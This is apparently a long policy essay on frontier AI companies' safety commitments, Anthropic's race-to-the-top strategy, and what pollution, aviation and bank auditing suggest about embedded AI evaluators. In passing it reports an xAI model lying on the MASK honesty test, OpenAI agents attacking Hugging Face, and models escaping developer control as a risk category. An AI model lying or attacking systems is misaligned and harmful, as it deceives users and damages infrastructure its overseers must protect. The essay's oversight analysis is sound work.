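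A more precise rule does not necessarily prevent such disputes, because the company can still decide what the rule covers. Musk's company xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later, by Gallagher's account, it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Google promised new safety tests after any material increase in performance. When a new version of its Deep Think mode scored more than twice as high as the Gemini 3 Pro model on a test of reasoning, Google first said that its safety tests of Gemini 3 Pro covered the new version, then added that it had run additional tests.

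Some laws now require companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to meet legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the Preparedness Framework as the company's own approach, which may go beyond those requirements. Gallagher considers Anthropic's legal document much thinner than its voluntary policy. A company with two documents can weaken its voluntary commitments without changing the legally binding ones.

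### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. The pledge did not cover computing power secured later, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the new total.

In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team had never come close to receiving 20%.

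The four years had not run out, and OpenAI could count safety research by other teams towards the total. But it had not published how it would calculate the 20%, so outsiders could not tell whether it was keeping its word. The commitment set no threshold, and OpenAI did not announce a revision. It did not publicly cite evidence that the research had become less urgent, nor did it blame a particular rival. Competition may well have played a part, because products and new models needed the same chips, but the public evidence does not establish this.

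### Models that companies held back

Companies have also delayed releases for safety work, at some commercial cost. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, after months of testing and safety work. In July 2025 it postponed its first open-weight models since GPT-2 to run more safety tests, and released them about three and a half weeks later. Commercial pressure seems to have shortened such delays. Obsolete cited an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Better tools could account for some of the difference.

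The most prominent recent example came from Anthropic in April 2026, less than two months after it dropped its pledge to pause. It decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. In June, Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure of the practical gain in finding them. Anthropic gave up sales by limiting access, though the decision also drew attention to how powerful the model was.

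Anthropic's policy did not require this restraint. The 2025 version listed hacking as an ability to watch and mentioned phased release as a possible response, but set no threshold. The third version set thresholds for weapons, sabotage and automated research, but not for hacking. The decision is therefore good evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company may act carefully without a binding rule. But Anthropic's first policy barred the company from releasing an ASL-3 model until expert testers had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it, including with cyberattacks. That binding rule was no longer in the policy by the time Anthropic withheld a model because of its hacking ability.

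On 9 June, about two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with added safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. This looks like the kind of conditional delay Anthropic had promised in 2023, with access widening once protections were ready. But if Mythos Preview was as far ahead of the trend as Epoch AI estimated, Anthropic could wait two months with little risk of a rival overtaking it. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were behind.

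## Does leading the field make it safer?

Holding back a model costs a company money, but a company that makes such sacrifices can still leave the world worse off. Amodei's claim that Anthropic lowers the overall risk from AI holds only if work at the frontier produces better safety methods, rivals copy them, and the company uses its influence to get better laws. These gains must also outweigh the speed that one more strong competitor adds to the race.

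### Safety research at the frontier

Researchers can't study how AI agents deceive people until some agent can do so. In his September essay, Amodei compares alignment research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and he calls today's models a gold mine. If he is right, the company with the most capable models can start on new problems first.

A lead can also give defenders time. Of the benefits Amodei claims, this one depends most clearly on being ahead. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had Mythos-class models as early as February 2026. Roughly 50 partners (Big Technology, *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*) had access before the general release in June. By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The partners therefore had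 several months to repair their systems, which they would not have had if the first company to build such a model had sold it to everyone at once.

Safety research depends less on leading the field. Researchers need very capable models, but a company six months behind the leader would still have models far beyond those of 2023. Anthropic's position has also not yet produced what its strategy most needs, which is a way to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote in September that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan" for this and was not clearly on track to find one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

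### What rivals have copied

Safety frameworks are the best evidence that good practices spread. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic's first, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covered twelve companies by 2025 and found that most of their policies shared elements such as thresholds for dangerous abilities and plans for protecting model weights. Amodei pointed to OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies in a June 2025 newspaper article, described in CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He also warned that companies might lose their reasons to be open as models became more powerful, so laws might be necessary.

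But Anthropic was not the only influence. METR had worked out the idea, the British government asked companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised governments in May 2024 that they would publish them. Anthropic probably made the idea look practical by going first. At the time, though, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable model available, so the best example of the Race to the Top comes from a period when Anthropic was behind. This fits Amodei's concession that the strategy works to some extent from that position, and counts against a remark that one of the company's critics attributes to Anthropic, "you can't do safety from second place".

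That critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine things in October 2026 that he thought were at odds with Anthropic's mission. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions that he said had made AI safer. Two items in the reply, which Mowshowitz printed, count against the theory that rivals copy good practices. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are so strict that they block some legitimate biologists, and Amodei says competitors sometimes win customers by advertising looser ones. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, and as far as Amodei knows, it is still the only frontier company to do so.

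Rivals have been quicker to copy other practices. Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators the same day Amodei did, and in April OpenAI planned to release a cybersecurity product to a small group of partners, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. These few cases suggest that companies readily copy practices that improve their reputation but resist those that drive customers away. If so, the Race to the Top will be weakest where safety measures lose companies the most business.

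### Influence over the law

Anthropic has supported rules that much of the industry opposed. Amodei's 2025 article argued against a proposal in Congress to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. That September the company endorsed SB 53, a California bill that required large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents (The Decoder, *Anthropic supports California's AI law*). Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in the law and argued for a stronger version. It is hard to tell how much difference the company made. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1, so it would almost certainly have failed without Anthropic's help. Anthropic's support may have mattered more for SB 53, since legislators could point to a leading developer willing to accept the rules.

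On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to congressional offices. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong law.

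Ketan Ramakrishnan, one of the first to comment on Anthropic's leaked draft bill, called it "astonishingly bad". Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, doubted that it would make people safer than having no federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it fairly reasonable, and more than other frontier companies had offered. He preferred its rules on auditors' access to those in the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, but found it weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the power to write new rules. He suggested that Anthropic may have had an innocent motive for this, because those are the powers that a hostile president could most easily turn against one company. The Trump administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon and made it suspend its best models for almost three weeks.

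Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied two days after the leak. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* as saying that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language and left out some things it wanted. Cimino promised to revise the section on state laws and to reconsider the thresholds. Criticism came from more than one side. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, objected that the bill would cover too many companies and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

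Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. This was clearly better than the draft, which outsiders had seen by then. Congress does seem to listen to frontier companies, but a company may use that access to ask for less than safety advocates already propose. If legislators treat Anthropic's position as the most that a responsible company could accept, a weak proposal from Anthropic could do more harm than the same proposal from a company with a worse reputation.

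### What another competitor adds to the race

AI companies respond to one another's releases. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the *New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red", and Google announced its own chatbot in February 2023. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first Claude by spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. This restraint did not prevent the race, because OpenAI released a chatbot anyway.

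The effect of Anthropic's later releases is harder to measure. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, OpenAI had already trained a large new model, code-named Spud, and was about to release it, so Mythos can have affected only the timing of that release. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, calculated that Mythos was well above the trend for Anthropic's own models but not for the field as a whole, since Claude had moved from behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Mythos #3* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted that the comparison meant much. Even if Naam is right, a company can speed up a race without exceeding the field's trend, because a leader with a rival close behind has less room to slow down.

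The other way a competitor speeds up the field is by raising money. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81 billion, the most of any company in history, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic had not existed, some of that money would have gone to other AI companies and some to other industries, but nobody knows in what proportions.

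Calvin's list includes Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its team designing custom chips, and the computing power it spends on speeding up its own research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and came before his call for a slower pace. That may clear the company of hypocrisy, but it doesn't defend the claim that leading the field makes it safer. The purchases are the main way Anthropic could be speeding up the race, so they should be weighed against the benefits of its lead even if any other company would have made them.

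A made-up example shows how much depends on speed. Suppose that without a certain company, dangerous AI would arrive in five years, and safety research would lower the chance of catastrophe from 20% by two percentage points a year, to 10%. With the company, research lowers the risk by three points a year. If the AI still takes five years, the risk falls to 5%. If the company shortens the wait to four years, the risk is 8%, and if it shortens the wait to three, the risk is 11%, higher than without the company. The company could therefore be right about all its safety work but wrong about whether it reduces the risk overall, because it misjudged the timing by two years.

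Amodei's September essay makes this drawback look larger. He writes that even "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. If so, a strategy that shortened that time by a year would need large safety benefits to make up for it.

### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic understood them, he wrote, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He argued that anyone hurrying to solve alignment during a race should need "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

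Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he said he had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor. He feared it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew. He gave up money by leaving before he owned any of his shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but stayed in his job. The two men seem to disagree much more about the strategy than about the risk.

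About ten days before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team and went to work for METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. He saw two obstacles to a slower pace. Companies that agreed to hold back together could face antitrust claims, and the public could not see what was happening inside them. Two resignations cannot show what most employees think, since people who accept a strategy have no reason to announce it. But as insiders, both men knew the argument for leading the field, and they rejected it without accusing their colleagues of bad faith.

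Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He had not signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he still thinks that pause made little sense, because researchers could have learned little from the models of the time. He wrote that he now wanted a slower pace because AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since roughly the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed embedded evaluators, limits that companies in democratic countries would agree on with their governments' help, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian states.

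Altman wrote that he agreed, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Endorsing a slowdown doesn't commit anyone to it. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter, and he founded xAI the same year. OpenAI's actions are better evidence. It had paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

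### New evidence, a late correction or only words

One argument that Amodei changed his mind for good reasons is that the Hugging Face attack was new in its scale. Anthropic also slowed its own work without waiting for its rivals to do the same. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving models to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

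His other reason, the speed-up in research, is weaker as new evidence because he had predicted it. In March 2025 he said that AI might be writing essentially all code within a year. That gave him at least 18 months to decide what to do when AI began to accelerate its own development. He could fairly reply that delay is most useful just before the danger arrives, when there are capable models to study, but he could still have said in 2025 how fast progress would have to be before Anthropic slowed down.

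His argument against the 2023 pause also has a gap. Anthropic is using the present delay partly to protect its model weights from theft, and he wants a slower pace partly to give the public time to deliberate. Companies and governments could have started on both tasks three years earlier, since neither needed the models of 2026, so the change looks at least partly like a late correction. The 2023 letter may still have been wrong, because a six-month pause might have achieved little.

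The most sceptical view is that Anthropic has not slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a programmer's blog, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. But Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in October, as a business risk, and the blogger takes this as a sign that the delay is real, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of whether investors thought the delay would be expensive.

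The releases are weaker evidence than they look, because Amodei never proposed to stop releasing models. The size of the delay is a better objection. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimated, a year that included a complete six-week halt would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks did at the old rate. The actual delay is not a complete halt, since smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic is also testing a rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He has given up part of Anthropic's lead, but the delay so far is much too small to offset the acceleration that alarmed him.

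### Making the strategy testable

Nobody can observe how the AI industry would have developed without Anthropic. Comparing the industry before and after the company's founding in 2021 doesn't isolate the company's effect, because computing power, investment and public concern all grew over the same period.

Supporters of the Race to the Top can count both good and bad results in its favour, as OpenAI could with iterative deployment. They can say that the strategy is working if rivals copy Anthropic's precautions, and that the world needs a careful leader even more if rivals don't. Critics can likewise dismiss every copied practice as public relations and every delay as marketing. Both sides could avoid this by saying beforehand what they expect and what would change their minds.

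| Part of the claim | What the company could state in advance | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Its safety methods keep up | The security and alignment results it needs before training its next model | It starts training without them |
| Rivals copy it | Which rivals will adopt a practice, such as the 14-day wait, and by what date | None of them has done so by then |
| It improves the law | The weakest federal bill for which it would give up state laws | It supports a weaker one |
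| It adds little speed | A limit on how fast its models improve, by a public measure | It goes over the limit |
| It would stop if necessary | The findings that would convince it that it cannot build AI safely | The findings appear and it continues |

Results like these would be informative but not conclusive. Suppose someone thinks the Race to the Top has a 50% chance of working. If it works, two rivals have an 80% chance of adopting a given practice within a year. If it doesn't, the chance is still 40%, because governments and customers may ask for the practice anyway. Adoption should then raise this person's confidence in the strategy from 50% to 67%, and a failure to adopt should lower it to 25%. Testing several such predictions would leave supporters and critics much less room to disagree.

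A public measure of speed is the hardest of these to design, but OpenAI has suggested one. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published how well its successive models predict text during pretraining, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using the figures to set a pace. The measure would miss gains from later stages of training, so a company could stay within the limit and still speed up. In 2024, Karnofsky suggested a simpler test, which checks whether companies list the important questions their frameworks leave open and eventually answer them.

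A company could also choose predictions that are bound to come true, so critics should help pick them. The company should be free to change its mind, as long as it publishes the old statement beside the new one and explains the difference.

The promise to stop is the most important and the vaguest. Amodei names no finding that would end his belief that safe AI is possible. Hubinger's statement that the company has no plan for superintelligence evidently did not end it. Anthropic could say how long it will continue without such a plan, or how capable its models may become before it must have one. An easier test comes in January, when the company will decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin pretraining. If it publishes its criteria before then, outsiders will be able to judge whether it met them.

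## What research on auditing in other industries shows

Published criteria are useful only if someone reliable checks whether a company has met them. Outsiders have been checking factories, aircraft makers, banks and listed companies for decades. Some of these checks exposed false claims, but others made false claims look more respectable.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The clearest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. The auditor was supposed to measure pollution on three visits a year and report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify auditors for false reports and close plants that exceeded pollution limits.

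*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different system, covering 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers moved about half the plants, chosen at random, to the new system. They randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned up to 50% more than the least accurate ones.

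Engineers also re-measured pollution at plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors made many of them up. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000.

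The regulator learned almost nothing from such an auditor's pass. Overall, 41% of plants were clean. Even if every clean plant had passed, only 41 of every 93 plants that passed, or 44%, would have been clean.

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

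Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a later publication from the researchers' network, J-PAL, describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollution, but the trial found no significant fall in air pollution.

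The reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from accurate audits, so the number of readings within the limits did not rise significantly either. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for a small breach, but it usually did so when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated effect fell to 0.11.

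### Which part of the change worked

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Weaker evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus, which began only in the second year, had its own effect. Reported pollution had been falling at plants in the new system, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, with no similar jump at the other plants. Something else might have changed at the same time, but the bonus is the most likely cause.

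Re-checking may also have worked on its own. Late in the trial, engineers began visiting plants in the old system too. Auditors reported more accurately at those plants when one of their clients had just been re-checked. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. They doubt that higher fees alone would have helped, because auditors could have kept the extra money and still invented the readings.

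The changes probably depended on one another, so an industry that adopts only the cheapest of them shouldn't expect the same 80% improvement. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract more clients, even if engineers occasionally caught a false reading. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, even a randomly assigned auditor would have a reason to skip the work.

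In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software that gives neither the auditor nor the regulator a choice. India's national Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 also require random assignment and bar auditors with ties to the project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the national system also needs pooled fees and re-audits by regulators.

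### How an honest auditor drifts

Don Moore, who also studied overconfidence, and three colleagues argue that most biased auditing is more innocent than inventing a reading, which the auditor knows is false. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), they call the process moral seduction. They wrote after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts.

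A company's managers hire the auditor and can replace them after a critical report, so the auditor has a reason to hope the accounts are sound. People with a stake in a conclusion tend to notice evidence for it and look harder for flaws in evidence against it, usually without realising. Auditors also judge figures somebody else has prepared, and in experiments, people were more willing to approve another person's self-serving proposal than to make one themselves.

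The bias can then grow from year to year. In the first year an auditor lets through a doubtful accounting practice. The next year the client goes a little further, and the auditor can't object without admitting that the earlier decision was wrong. By the fourth year the two may be hiding the problem together. If each year an auditor accepts a profit figure 3% more generous than the standard accepted the year before, no single step looks serious, but after ten years the accounts could overstate profits by 34%. A new auditor would compare the accounts with the rules and see the whole gap at once.

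Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) later tested part of the theory in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They report that people affiliated with an interested party made biased judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The participants' private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said.

The full account of drift is still partly a hypothesis. It relies on escalation of commitment, which researchers have had trouble reproducing in experiments. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that there is only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse, and that studies conflict on whether consulting fees bias auditors. Nelson, a critic, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts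 of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was the greater risk. The Gujarat trial later supplied strong evidence that changing auditors' incentives changes what they report, though in pollution auditing rather than accounting.

If the theory is right, investigators who search for an email proving corruption will often find nothing, because nobody meant to deceive. Harsher penalties will also do little, since an auditor who upsets a client loses income now, while a lawsuit is distant and may never come. Moore and colleagues recommend changing the audit firm regularly, whereas the American reform that followed Enron required only a change of the partner in charge. They also want auditors to answer to respected experts whose opinions they cannot guess in advance, because people then examine their own reasoning more critically. Such experts need protection too,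 since Arthur Andersen's leaders overruled the advice of the firm's internal standards group on Enron.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered the flight-control software MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Pilots were largely unaware that the software existed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had delegated much of that work to Boeing. Some Boeing employees act as the FAA's representatives and check that designs comply with its rules. This gives the FAA expertise it would struggle to hire, and these employees can see far more than a visiting inspector could. But they still work for the company whose designs they check.

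The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that one of these representatives had raised concerns in 2016 about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which occurred in both crashes. His colleagues at Boeing dismissed the concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly, and he did not pass them on to the FAA, because the rules did not require him to. A Boeing test pilot had also taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing was not required to share the test with the FAA and did not.

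Somebody had noticed the danger more than two years before the crashes, but the check failed because the warning went to people with a reason to discount it. Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. In a November 2016 internal survey, 39% of the FAA's representatives at Boeing said they had experienced undue pressure. OpenAI's leaders likewise missed the importance of the agents' message board, which their staff had found.

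Formal independence from Boeing did not protect the FAA's own staff either. The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, including over a rudder cable on the 737 MAX. In a 2020 survey, 54% of employees in the FAA's aircraft certification service said it did not delegate work appropriately. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft after the first crash, but did so only three days after the second, when China, the European Union and Canada had already grounded it.

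Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, often in severe language, but many of its main findings are based on records and surveys from Boeing and the FAA. The report does not show that delegation always fails. Flying had become much safer over the previous two decades, while manufacturers did much of the certification work themselves.

### Examiners who work inside banks

American regulators station teams of examiners inside the largest banks year-round. These examiners are the closest equivalent to the embedded evaluators that AI companies have promised to let in. They work for the government, so the bank cannot hire or fire them.

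After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the danger. In his 2009 report, Beim described examiners who deferred too much to the banks and did too little to follow up on problems. The banks knew far more than the examiners did, and some supervisors thought avoiding confrontation would get them better information. One employee said he had seen this capture of supervisors by the banks set in within weeks of starting the job.

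Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed placed at Goldman Sachs in 2011, secretly recorded meetings with her colleagues. She had concluded that the bank lacked a proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she said her superiors pressed her to change the finding and then dismissed her. The New York Fed denied that her findings were the reason for her dismissal. Examiners with access can also look in the wrong place. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades by its London office, even though dozens of examiners were working at the bank.

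Interviews and a disputed dismissal cannot show how common capture is, or that working inside a bank causes it. A stronger 2014 study by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared state and federal regulators, who take turns examining the same American banks on a fixed schedule. Federal regulators lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state regulators did. The state regulators gave more weight to the local economy, which a harsh rating might hurt, and did not seem to be seeking jobs at the banks. Checkers can thus come to share a company's concerns without wanting anything from it, though this study did not compare resident examiners with visiting ones.

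There is also good evidence that close supervision helps. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared banks of similar size, some of which were among the largest in their Federal Reserve district and so got more attention from supervisors. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier earnings, and did not grow more slowly. Removing examiners from banks to keep the examiners independent could therefore do more harm than good. Regulators instead rotate the leaders of examination teams every few years, much as Moore and colleagues recommend for auditors.

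### Five questions about any outside check

These cases differ in who chooses the checker, who pays, what the checker may see, who learns the result and who can stop the activity.

| Question | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Boeing 737 MAX | Large American banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | The plant | Chance | Boeing, under FAA oversight | The regulator |
| Who pays? | The plant | A common pool | Boeing | The regulator, partly from fees on banks |
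| What can the checker see? | Pollution on arranged visits | The same, with surprise re-checks | Most of what colleagues see | Most internal records |
| Who learns the result? | The plant and the regulator | The same | Boeing, and the FAA if told | The bank and its regulators |
| Who can stop the activity? | The regulator | The regulator | The FAA | The regulators |

In Gujarat, the regulator's power to close plants did not change, but it became more useful once the regulator could trust the reports. The FAA also had the power to act on Boeing, but it wasn't warned. In both cases, the people who could act lacked accurate information that someone else had or could easily have collected.

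Bank supervision shows that changing who chooses and pays the checker is not enough to make the checker independent, because examiners still depended on bankers for information and worked beside them every day. A checker with a legal right to the company's records has less need to stay on good terms with the company than one who relies on an invitation, as METR does.

Publication is the hardest of the five to settle, because there are sometimes good reasons for secrecy. Regulators keep banks' ratings confidential partly because a bad one could start a run on a bank that might otherwise recover. But a checker who cannot publish a finding can still be required to report it to someone with the power to act. Boeing's representative had no such duty, though he could have told the FAA without revealing commercial secrets to Airbus.

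### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The Gujarat system worked partly because everyone agreed on what to measure. The limit for particles in smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the chance that an AI model will sabotage its developer. If a second evaluator reaches a different answer, nobody can yet tell which evaluator was more accurate and should get the bonus.

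Aviation and banking also have long records of accidents and failures. Investigators of the 737 MAX traced two crashes to the same software, and then to the decisions behind it. AI has had incidents but not the kind of catastrophe its developers most fear, so an evaluator who wrongly calls a model safe may go uncorrected for years. If the first clear evidence of the mistake is a catastrophe, it will come too late to improve the next audit.

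Random assignment also needs a supply of qualified auditors. About 40 audit firms took part in Gujarat, whereas one organisation, METR, carried out all five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. With so few evaluators, sending a different one each time could mean sending someone who doesn't understand the evidence.

However, the lack of settled standards makes the psychology of auditing more relevant to AI, because bias affects judgement most when the evidence is ambiguous. An accountant whose judgement has become biased can at least check the accounts against written rules, but an AI evaluator who has spent months with a company's researchers may have little to go by except the judgement they share.

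Some claims about AI are nearly as easy to re-check as measurements of factory smoke, including whether test environments are sealed, whether safety filters are running and how much computing power goes to safety research. Evaluators could have a random sample of these claims re-checked without notice, as in Gujarat, while researchers work out how to measure the larger risks.

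## Who checks AI companies now

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested frontier models in the weeks before release. A company would give a specialist organisation early access to test a model for certain dangers. OpenAI has arranged such tests since GPT-4, and those for GPT-5 covered areas including hacking, deception and the planning of laboratory work. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. On 12 September 2026, Amodei and Altman each promised to admit embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's. Both companies had signed agreements by the end of November, on very different terms.

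### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA. Anthropic's employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague. The METR staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (how they are built). Anthropic worries about the architecture leaking because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company will generally try to share such details when an important question depends on them.

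METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication and can only require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). As written, these terms are much better than those of METR's eleven-week investigation, in which Anthropic could redact anything not already public.

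METR is the only evaluator on the highest of three tiers. Evaluators on the middle tier can also publish without approval, but they see less than METR does. Those on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is on the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic can therefore stop SecureBio from publishing its review, which covers the same area where Anthropic's filters failed for eleven months.

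Anthropic says it starts new partners on the lowest tier because they first need to show that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills. That is sensible, but it means Anthropic sees an evaluator's first findings before deciding how freely that evaluator may publish the next ones. Anthropic has said it will consider widening SecureBio's rights after the current review.

### OpenAI's four agreements

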